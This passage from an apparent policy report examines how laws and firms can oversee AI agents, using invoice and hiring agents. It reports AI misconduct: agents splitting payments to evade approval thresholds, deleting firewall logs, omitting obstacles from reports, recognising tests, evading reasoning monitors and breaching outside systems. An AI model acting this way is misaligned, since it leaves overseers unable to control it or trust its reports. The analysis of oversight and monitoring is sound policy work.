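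One case is weak evidence on whether these rules make failures rarer, and the public seldom hears about errors that a control stopped. A better test would compare the rate of erroneous orders at many brokers before and after the rule took effect. The results would still be hard to interpret, because US exchanges introduced their own curbs on extreme price moves in the same period. The argument for the rules therefore rests mainly on how the controls work, because software that enforces a cap will stop any order above it.

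The furniture maker could still repeat Knight's mistake. Its scaffolding checks that a payment is below €5,000 and then passes it to the payment tool. If the tool resends payments whenever the bank is slow to respond, it could pay the timber merchant €4,400 twenty times after one successful check. To prevent this, the furniture maker would need a daily ceiling that applies after the last component that can repeat a payment.

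### Why trading suits this kind of rule

Several features of share trading make such controls easy to write into law and enforce. The accounts-payable agent has some of these features, but an agent that writes emails or code has few.

| What makes the rule workable | Share trading | Accounts-payable agent | Agent that writes emails or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical limits | Price, size and total exposure reveal many errors | Amounts reveal some errors, but not a wrong payee | Numbers reveal little about the content |
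| A single gateway | The broker's connection to the exchange | The bank connection, if the company closes other routes | A mail server or code repository, often with ways around it |
| Standard messages | Fixed fields for the share, price and quantity | Fixed fields for payments, free text in emails and invoices | Mostly free text or code |
| A licensed firm | The broker | The bank, but not the furniture maker | Usually none |
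| A supervisor with data | The SEC can examine brokers and obtain their records | No authority routinely reviews the agent's decisions | No authority routinely reviews them |

Numerical limits would work well if the accounts-payable agent went wrong as SMARS did and suddenly paid hundreds of invoices twice. They would do little against the forged email, which changes the payee but not the amount. A broker can also compare an order with the current market price. The furniture maker can compare an invoice with its own purchase order, but it can't use the purchase order to check whether a new bank account is genuine.

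The bank is the closest equivalent to the broker. It has a licence to protect, it receives payments in a standard format, and it could enforce a daily limit even if the furniture maker's software failed. But it sees only the payment, not the email that led the agent to change the account.

An email agent is much harder to regulate this way. A company can cap the number of messages the agent sends, which would stop a flood of spam, but a single message containing a customer's medical history can do serious harm. A mail server can check the recipient's address because it has a fixed format, but it can't check whether the recipient should have the attached file.

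Knight's failure is relevant to coding agents because it began with a software update. A coding agent resembles the technician who missed a server more than it resembles SMARS, and no cap on the size of a change would have caught the technician's mistake. The EU's duties on testing and authorising releases are more useful here, since a company can hold back an agent's code until it passes tests and somebody approves it. But these duties depend on choosing the right tests. Knight followed good practice by releasing its code in stages over several days, and still did not discover the missing update. Its attempt to undo the release made the problem worse.

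### What British supervisors expect of firms that use agents

Financial supervisors now have to decide how their rules apply to AI agents inside banks and insurers. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has long said it will not write special rules for AI. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, reports that firms welcomed this approach but struggled to apply the existing rules to new uses.

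In October 2026 the FCA responded with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work, its contacts with industry and the tests that firms run in its AI Lab. According to LawFuel, the guidance covers governance, the ability to keep services running and the treatment of customers, especially vulnerable ones. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, reports that the regulator sees a risk that firms will rely too much on AI providers.

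The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November, shortly after a joint statement with three other UK regulators. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) summarises the main points. Responsibility stays with the regulated firm and its senior managers, even if another company supplied the agent. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the agent has, what risks it creates, and which controls they need in real time and under stress.

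Firms should also prepare for customers who use their own agents. The FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do and how the customer can get help. It also asks them to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all, and what liabilities they would take on. The FCA does not supervise furniture makers, but if the furniture maker had a British bank, these questions could lead the bank to set conditions for the company's accounts-payable agent.

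A technology company can also come under direct supervision if its agent does regulated work, such as giving financial advice or providing payment services. Calling itself a technology provider does not exempt it.

These expectations are much less specific than the trading rules. A broker must automatically block orders above its capital limit, whereas a bank has to decide for itself which controls its agent needs and justify the choice. That seems reasonable for agents that do many different jobs. For an agent that only makes payments, the FCA could probably be more specific, because payments have most of the features that make trading controls workable.

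### Senior managers' personal accountability

The FCA can also hold individual managers responsible. Under the UK's Senior Managers Regime, a financial firm assigns each important area of its business to a named person, whose appointment needs FCA approval. That manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in that area. In December 2025, before the new guidance, an FCA official said the regulator would apply this regime to firms' use of agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

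The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) tests the regime against five levels of autonomy, using the same names for the human role as Feng and colleagues. Mills concludes that the regime works well while people operate the AI, collaborate with it or decide on its recommendations. It becomes more complex when people only approve actions that the AI has prepared. The regime is under most pressure when the AI acts within set limits and people merely observe, because a manager may then struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

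If a British bank used the accounts-payable agent for its own suppliers, payments below €5,000 would fall into that last category. The bank could still name the manager responsible for them, but it is much less clear what she would have to do about hundreds of daily payments that nobody reviewed beforehand. She might be able to defend a tested daily ceiling and regular sample checks, but Mills does not set a standard and reports that firms want clearer guidance on reasonable steps.

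Parliament's Treasury Committee had made a similar request in January 2026. According to Aveni's *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), a blog post from an AI vendor, it asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance senior managers need about AI that might harm consumers. In its summary, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects clarification of how the regime applies to autonomous AI, but no change to the regime itself.

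Mills argues that personal accountability could stop a firm from pursuing growth above all else and treating fines as a business expense. This is a good argument about managers who know they are taking a risk, but it fits Knight less well. Knight stood to lose far more from a trading failure than from any fine, and the SEC found that its chief executive believed the certification was correct. If collecting signatures from senior colleagues counted as taking reasonable steps, the chief executive had taken them. A more useful standard would require managers to have someone find out what happens when the system fails.

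Some risks are also beyond any one manager's control. Mills warns that if many firms use the same model, an outage or a faulty update could affect them all at once, even if each firm had sensible controls. Similar models might also lead firms to make similar decisions, such as withdrawing credit from the same customers. UK law partly addresses these risks by allowing the Treasury to designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the financial system. Regulators can then oversee the services it provides to financial firms. This is closer to regulating the model's supplier than the workflow, so even a system built around accountable firms may need some control over their suppliers.

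A supervisor needs comparable data from many firms to detect such patterns. Mills recommends that the FCA use AI to monitor the market almost continuously, with people still deciding on interventions. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA intends to become an "agentic regulator" that automates more of its supervision and intervenes faster. How well this works will depend on the data, and records of an agent's reasoning are much harder to standardise than records of share trades.

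### The American guidance that leaves agents out

US bank supervisors have long had guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced its 2011 guidance with a version issued jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. A credit-scoring formula is a typical example.

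The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a statistical model that estimates whether a borrower will repay, but not an agent that pays out the loan. The exclusion makes less practical difference than it seems to, because the guidance is not enforceable and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI, quotes a footnote that leaves banks to determine suitable controls for excluded tools through their own risk management. The agencies also promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

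Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the exclusion.

By the autumn, the OCC (2026) had issued a new framework for bank examiners, aimed mainly at generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence" in line with the recent executive order. It describes sixteen areas that examiners may look at, including the agent's permitted uses, human oversight, testing, suppliers and recovery from failures. The framework does not treat AI as a separate category of risk, so if an agent sends money to the wrong account, the bank should manage that as an operational risk, much as it would if a clerk had made the mistake.

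The framework suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible harm from a failure grows. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may therefore need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents. An OCC examiner who found that a bank had raised its agent's payment limit a hundredfold would have good reason to ask for stronger controls, whereas the higher limit would not change the agent's risk class under the EU's AI Act. But the framework's controls are illustrative, and examiners have to use their judgement, so they might ask for different controls at two banks with similar agents.

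By June, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers in September for examiners to use. A bank that puts an agent in charge of payments should expect an examiner to ask about it, even though the national guidance on model risk does not apply.

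## Does requiring human approval keep people in control?

A bank that has to show an examiner how it controls a payment agent can say that a person approves the payments. Many lawmakers also rely on human oversight to control automated decisions, but their laws differ in what people must do, and few require a person to approve an agent's actions in advance.

### Before, during or after the action

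A person can take part in an agent's work in at least four ways.

| Form of involvement | Invoice agent | Hiring agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The clerk confirms every tool call | A recruiter confirms every ranking and email | Too many requests |
| Approving a plan | The clerk agrees the steps for an unusual invoice | A recruiter agrees the criteria and steps before screening starts | The agent may need to change the plan |
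| Supervising, with power to interrupt | The clerk watches a log and can halt payments | A recruiter watches the shortlist form and can halt the emails | She has to notice the problem in time |
| Reviewing a decision on appeal | The clerk reopens a payment after a supplier complains | A recruiter reconsiders an applicant who objects | The harm has already happened |

Approving each action gives the clerk the most control, since nothing happens without her. Approving a plan takes less of her time, but an agent often can't decide on its plan until it has read the material. The clerk's agent searched the delivery notes for the timber merchant's 44 boards only because the invoice and the order differed. An instruction hidden in a PDF would also take effect after the clerk had given her approval, unless other software kept the agent to the approved plan.

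Review on appeal saves effort because reviewers look only at cases where somebody objects, but it relies on the affected person to raise the objection. A timber merchant who isn't paid will complain, but a rejected applicant may have no reason to suspect that an agent ranked her too low.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

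The article mostly requires that people be able to supervise a system and interrupt it. It requires them to confirm an output before anyone acts on it in only one case, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must then verify the match separately, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

A provider can build oversight measures into its product or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend use if the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

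Gardhouse and colleagues find a gap between the two articles. The provider must specify oversight measures, but in their reading nothing clearly obliges the deployer to implement them. The deployer's general duty to follow instructions may not extend to setting up a complex oversight process, and its duty to monitor requires little more than watching. They find this odd because the deployer is closest to what the system does.

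The gap may be narrower than they suggest. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", so its drafters evidently expected deployers to implement those measures. If the manual for a hiring agent required a recruiter to read every CV before a rejection goes out, the furniture maker would probably have to comply, but a manual that required only "appropriate human oversight" would oblige it to do very little. Providers have a commercial reason to prefer the vaguer wording, because an agent that needs a recruiter to read every CV is harder to sell.

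Neither article limits how many cases one overseer may handle in an hour. Both will apply to hiring agents from December 2027.

### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, the law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

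Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the rules that apply to recruitment agents, but not among those for invoice-processing agents. Paying a company's bill is not normally a decision about a person, although a sole trader might have a case if the agent dropped him as a supplier.

The word "solely" gives companies a reason to put a person at the end of the process. If the agent prepares 200 rejections and a recruiter sends them all with one click, the furniture maker could argue that a human decided. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities reject this argument. They say the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture.

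The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to sign a contract. The same reasoning could apply to an agent's ranking of job applicants. Whether the ranking counts as an automated decision might then depend more on how often recruiters depart from it than on who signs the rejection letter.

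### Colorado's definition of a real review

Colorado has gone further than the EU in defining what a reviewer must do. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), signed in May, replaced a 2024 AI law that never took effect. Its duties start on 1 January 2027 and apply when automated technology materially influences a decision about a person in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. The law covers ranking job applicants but not paying suppliers.

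If the furniture maker turned down an applicant in Colorado after its agent ranked her low, it would have 30 days to explain the agent's role. She could then ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained to conduct the review and have the authority to change the decision. He must consider the available relevant primary evidence, which would presumably include her CV, and must not "default to the system output". He also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output.

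This is a good definition, but the right to a review arises only after a bad outcome, and the company has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 5,000 applicants might argue that careful reviews cost too much, even though applicants in a pool that large are the most likely to have had no human attention the first time.

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January. A draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, would require the company's explanation to describe the roles of both the agent and any human reviewer. In one example, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that the system's score counted equally with its interviewers' scores. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the draft would also require companies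 to staff and document the review process, and to use an independent reviewer where feasible.

Business groups object to the law's scope and timing. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) warned that if the law covered routine matters such as shift changes, reviewers would have less time for people who had lost a job or been refused one. The association has an interest in a narrow law, but its point about reviewers' attention is sound. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The October draft kept the January date, and the state promised only to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations".

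California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day but use human review differently. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover only technology that makes a significant decision without human involvement. Colorado also covers tools that only guide or assist. A system falls outside California's rules if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A California employer can therefore avoid the rules by employing reviewers who meet these conditions. It can also avoid them in practice, until someone investigates, by employing reviewers who only appear to meet them.

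### How long would it take to check everything?

Suppose the furniture maker wanted its clerk to approve every action of the invoice agent. The agent handles 400 invoices a day and takes about five actions on each, from opening the attachment to saving a note, or about 2,000 actions a day. The other figures in this example are illustrative.

- At 30 seconds per action, review takes 60,000 seconds, or about 17 hours. The company would need at least two full-time clerks who did nothing else.
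- If 0.5% of the actions are wrong, the agent makes 10 errors a day.
- If the clerks catch 70% of the errors, they stop seven and approve three.

On average, each clerk would see one bad request in every 200, or roughly one every hour and forty minutes, and should approve the rest. In thirty seconds, a clerk can check that an amount matches an order but doesn't have time to telephone a supplier.

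A second check would reduce missed errors from three a day to about one, but it would bring the total work to 33 hours. That reduction assumes the two checks are fully independent, and one convincing forgery may well fool both clerks.

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that effective oversight can take so much human work that it removes the agent's main advantage, working without people. In this example, the two clerks might process many of the invoices themselves in the time they would spend on effective oversight.

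### How often do reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

The assumed 70% may be optimistic or pessimistic, depending on the task, but experiments suggest that people often miss rare errors. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task resembling baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Checking an invoice is a different skill, but the errors the clerk has to catch would be even rarer than the tools were.

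A machine's wrong recommendation can mislead even experienced reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms using what they believed was an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some of its suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience gave the right rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the very experienced 46%. These trained specialists could see the primary evidence, while many approval screens show less.

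Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested something close to the furniture maker's hiring process in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They had 528 people choose between job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of which favoured candidates of a particular race. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. With biased AI, they favoured the same group as the system up to 90% of the time. They were not professional recruiters with their own jobs at stake, so the effect could be smaller in a real personnel office. Still, having a person make the final decision doesn't guarantee that they will decide independently of the AI.

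Adding people or warnings has limited benefit. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues compared individuals with two-person crews on simulated flight tasks with an automated aid. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the aid failed to report and to follow its wrong advice. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss unreported problems. These results raise doubts about relying on awareness, as Article 14 partly does. They are less relevant to the article's two-person check for biometric identification, because that rule requires the two people to verify the match separately.

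### What users do with permission requests

Coding agents provide the best recent data on workplace approvals, because many ask before they change a file or run a command. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless. If only 0.5% of the invoice agent's actions were wrong, a perfect clerk would approve 99.5% of them. But if users expect to say yes nearly every time, they have little reason to read each request closely. Anthropic treats this approval fatigue as a problem.

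Users can also turn off approval requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people supervise, from approving each action to intervening when something looks wrong. That's plausible for programmers, who can read the code, run tests and usually restore an earlier version. A clerk watching hundreds of payments has fewer signs that something is wrong and less chance of reversing a mistaken payment. The data also come from the company that sells the agent, and its heaviest users probably trusted it more to begin with.

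The change from 20% to over 40% is probably the more important finding for regulators, because a provider could ship an agent with all approval steps switched on and satisfy an inspector, but many of its customers could then switch them off within months.

### When a stop button doesn't help

Supervision with power to interrupt depends on a stop that works. Gardhouse and colleagues identify two conditions that agents often fail to meet.

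An automatic stop needs a trigger that someone can specify in advance. The furniture maker can set its software to halt the agent if payments exceed €200,000 in a day. It can't write a similar trigger for a hiring agent that gradually starts ranking people with career breaks lower, because there is no single event to detect. Monitoring software might find the pattern, but only if someone had thought to look for it. A human supervisor has the same difficulty, since each ranking may look reasonable on its own.

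Rollback works only if the system has a safe earlier state to return to. If the agent has changed a supplier's address, the software can restore the old one. But if the agent has sent 200 rejection emails, restoring the applicant database doesn't unsend them. The furniture maker could write to the applicants again, but the best ones may have accepted other jobs.

Stopping the agent partway through a task can itself cause trouble. If the clerk halts it after it has paid an invoice but before it has marked the invoice as paid, it may pay again when it restarts. Article 14 calls for a stop that brings the system to "a safe state", so the provider must define that state for every point in the task. For the invoice agent, it might mean finishing or cancelling the current payment and recording which happened before shutting down. An agent that can choose its own steps has many more possible half-finished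 states than a script.

### Reviewing fewer actions, and reviewing them properly

These problems are worst when people review everything. The furniture maker could have its clerk review only actions that are rare, costly or hard to undo. If 20 payments a day exceed €5,000 and four suppliers ask to change their bank accounts, the clerk could spend ten minutes on each of these 24 actions, long enough to phone the timber merchant. That would take four hours, about a quarter of the time needed to glance at all 2,000 actions.

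The same Anthropic study of autonomy suggests that this could be practical for many agents. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer interface were irreversible. But the estimate combines different kinds of customers, the largest group being in software engineering, and Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions. A fifth of the invoice agent's actions are payments, so its clerk would still have to leave most payments to automated limits and sample checks.

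*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes organising selective review through a separate component that all of a company's agents call when they need a person. The component determines when a person must step in, who that should be, whether she approves, corrects or only monitors, and how the request reaches her. The company could then change a threshold for all its agents in one place. The paper proposes a design and does not measure how well reviewers perform.

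Two of their suggestions need care. Calling a person when the model's confidence is low would catch an unreadable invoice, but it could miss a good forgery, which the model may classify as genuine with high confidence. They also suggest treating repeated approvals as a sign that the company can safely automate an action. If the clerk has been approving everything unread because she is tired, her approvals are not evidence that the action is safe.

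A legal requirement for "human approval" would not settle any of this. To get the benefits of selective review, a rule would need to specify at least the following.

- It should define the actions that need approval by their effects, such as any payment to a changed account. Financial thresholds should add up related payments. Nannini and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may lead agents to evade oversight, and an agent rewarded for clearing its queue might learn to split a €9,800 payment into two of €4,900.
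- The reviewer should see the original evidence and have a way to check it that doesn't depend on the agent. A summary written by the agent could repeat the mistake she is supposed to find.
- The company should have to show that she has enough time for the number of cases she receives, and that she can refuse without a penalty for slowing the work down.
- If nobody answers, the action should wait. Otherwise a busy afternoon has the same effect as switching the approval step off.
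- Only a named manager should be able to switch it off or raise the threshold, and the company should record each change.
- The company should test whether reviewers catch errors, since a record of approvals can't show this.

Airports already run tests of this kind. Software adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices them. A company could do the same with forged account changes, as long as its software blocked any that the clerk approved. The tests might also help her stay alert by making bad requests less rare. Fifty tests would give only a rough estimate, since catching 35 of them is consistent with a true detection rate between about 56% and 81%. An inspector would still learn more from those tests than from 50,000 approvals with no record of what the clerk looked at.

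Selective review works less well when most actions are serious. If 300 people apply for a job and the hiring agent rejects 290 of them, each rejection matters to the applicant. Spending ten minutes on each would take about 48 hours, and the furniture maker might as well have its recruiters read the applications. It could instead have recruiters review a random sample of applications without seeing the agent's ranking, along with every appeal. The sample could reveal that the agent penalises career breaks, but recruiters would never review most of the wrongful rejections.

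## Can firms and regulators see what agents do?

Random samples, appeals and tests of reviewers all depend on a reliable record of what the agent did. Without one, the furniture maker might learn that a payment had gone to a thief but not how, and an inspector could check only what the company chose to tell her.

### Tracing one wrong payment

Suppose the forged email works and the €4,400 owed to the timber merchant goes to the thief. The merchant gives customers 30 days to pay, so it complains a month later, after the agent has handled more than 8,000 other invoices. To work out what went wrong, the furniture maker needs several records, but it holds only some of them.

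| Record | What it would settle | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| The email and PDF exactly as they arrived | Whether they contained hidden instructions | Furniture maker |
| All the text the model received, including stored notes | Whether an old note contributed to the mistake | System provider |
| Model version and settings | Whether an update had changed the agent's behaviour | System provider and model developer |
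| Tool calls and their results | When the account changed, and what the agent checked first | System provider |
| Permissions in force that day | Whether the agent had the right to edit bank details | Furniture maker and system provider |
| Approvals and confirmations | Whether anyone telephoned the merchant | Furniture maker |
| Payment instruction | Where the money went | Bank |

The audit trail can break wherever one company hands over to another. If the agent and the clerk share a login, the bank can't tell which of them sent the instruction. The system provider may have requested the developer's newest model without recording which version it used. The developer may delete its customers' traffic after a few weeks, before the merchant complains. Even if all four companies kept good records, they might have no common reference number to match them by. Attaching one to the invoice all the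 way from the email to the bank would solve this, as a parcel number does for couriers. But the furniture maker has no contract with the developer, so the system provider would have to arrange the developer's part.

The agent must also be unable to change the records. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, an insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has permission to write almost anywhere. The furniture maker should therefore have its scaffolding write the log to storage that the agent can't edit.

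A company could also make the log tamper-evident. Each entry would include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changed an entry, the code in the next one would no longer match. Somebody with full control of the log could recalculate all the codes, so an outside party should hold a copy of the latest one. This would reveal changes to the log, but not anything the company never recorded.

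### What the AI Act requires firms to record

The AI Act's logging duties will cover the hiring agent but not the invoice agent. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetimes. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

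The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. For a hiring agent, it doesn't mention model versions, permissions or approvals, so a provider and an inspector could disagree about whether a log with little detail is enough. Technical standards may settle that.

Six months could also be too short a time to keep logs. The hiring agent that gradually began to rank people with career breaks lower took six months to show the pattern. By the time somebody noticed, the company could lawfully have deleted the earliest logs, which would show how the agent ranked people before it changed.

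### Which agent was it?

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) proposes three ways to make agents easier to follow: identifiers that show which agent took an action, monitoring while the agent works, and logs for later investigation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei et al., 2025) adds shared systems for tying an agent to a legally responsible person or company and for certifying claims about that agent.

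If the payment instruction carried an identifier, the bank could see that the furniture maker's invoice agent had sent it and that this agent may pay no more than €5,000 at a time. The bank could then set a lower daily limit for the agent than for the clerk. After a complaint, both companies could use the identifier to look up the same agent.

An identifier is only as secure as the key behind it. A thief who steals a long-lived key, or one that several agents share, can act under an agent's name, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that detection software may accept the activity as normal. Some agents also create sub-agents for parts of a task, so the scheme has to specify whether each sub-agent gets its own identifier. In the forged-email case, the identifier would be genuine. The bank could use it to check whose agent was paying, but not whether the account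 belonged to the timber merchant.

Staufer and colleagues found that in 2025 only seven of the 30 agents in their index had stable, published technical details that websites could use to identify them. At least six sent traffic that looked as if it came from an ordinary person's browser.

A public register is harder to design than an identifier. The AI Act sets up an EU database in which providers must register most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The database will list products, so it could show that a hiring agent is on sale, but it won't show every private company that uses the agent or what permissions each has granted. A public list of every running agent would soon be out of date, because companies may start an agent for a single task and delete it an hour later.

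An internal register is more practical. For each agent, the furniture maker could record an owner, a purpose, its permissions and the location of its logs. An inspector could compare that list with the keys the company's systems have issued and ask the company to explain any key that matched no entry.

### Agents that nobody approved

The register will miss agents that staff run on their own initiative. A clerk might connect a personal agent to her work mailbox and let it answer suppliers. The mail system would record its messages as hers, and the agent's logs would stay in her private account, even after she left the company.

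The furniture maker can look for such agents by checking which outside applications have access to its mailboxes, and it can stop employees from granting access without approval. It won't find an agent this way if the clerk runs it on her home computer with copied files, and a strict ban may encourage her to hide it. The company would probably learn more by offering an approved agent that does the same job and letting employees report their experiments without punishment.

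The AI Act defines a deployer as someone who uses an AI system under its own authority, so a company could argue that it is not the deployer of an agent it had forbidden employees to use. Without a clear rule, a company might be better off not knowing about unapproved agents. A duty to take reasonable steps to find them would remove some of that advantage.

### What developers publish about safety

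The furniture maker's log covers only its own agent. To learn how the product behaves elsewhere, the company depends largely on what the provider and developer publish. Staufer and colleagues found no published internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. They found published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

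These figures cover documents that were public at the end of 2025. Some providers may show more to large customers under confidentiality agreements, and newer products may be better documented. But the timber merchant can't sign such an agreement, and a small furniture maker probably lacks the bargaining power to get one.

### What monitoring software can establish

A person can't read thousands of log entries a day, so companies use software to monitor agents and raise alerts. Some monitors apply fixed rules, and others use a second model to judge the agent's actions. A monitor can reliably detect that a recorded action broke a clear rule, for example that an agent paid a changed account with no recorded confirmation. It is less reliable at judging whether an action was justified, because that may depend on facts outside the log. If it raises no alert, the company knows only that the monitor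 found nothing suspicious in the records it received.

A monitor's usefulness also depends on how rare the problem is. If fewer than 1% of actions are bad, a monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of good actions will produce more false alarms than correct ones.

- The invoice agent takes 2,000 actions a day. If ten contain ordinary errors, the monitor catches nine and raises about 20 false alarms, which a clerk can check.
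- If the target is a forged account change that arrives once a month, checking every action produces about 400 false alarms for each forgery. The clerk would soon stop reading them.
- If the monitor checks only the four account changes a day, it raises about one false alarm a month.

The third monitor is no more accurate than the second. It works better because the company has decided in advance which actions matter.

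A company also cannot rely on an agent's own account of its work. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, however, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An invoice agent that made the same kind of omission might fail to find the delivery note, pay the invoice anyway and report only that it had processed it. The log of tool calls would contain the failed search, so monitoring software could compare the log with the agent's report and flag the omission.

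The model's system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), also describes more signs that the model recognises when it is being tested. Such a model may behave better in a test than it would in an accounts department, so records from actual use are more valuable. In some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The safest evidence therefore comes from systems that the model doesn't write to, such as the bank's payment records and the scaffolding's log.

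### Who has to report an incident?

Even if the logs showed exactly how the thief got the €4,400, the furniture maker would not have to tell an AI regulator, but data protection law might require a report. If the merchant were a sole trader, his bank details would be personal data, and an unauthorised change to them could count as a breach. The furniture maker would then have 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put the merchant at risk.

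The main AI laws require reporting only for more serious events. By July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the US state laws that followed with the EU's rules.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
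|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements |
| AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of systemic-risk models | Serious incidents, which under the Code include serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; the Code sets 2 to 15 days, with 5 for cybersecurity breaches |
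| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same incidents as California | 72 hours, from January 2027 |

Article 73 was due to start in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so it will presumably have no practical effect until the postponed rules for those systems apply.

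New York's deadline is much shorter than California's, but both apply only to events that meet the states' definition of a critical safety incident. Fischer and Presta find that no known case of an agent breaking out of its test environment has clearly met that definition. They also describe how slowly companies disclosed events when the decision was left to them. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised to Australia and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

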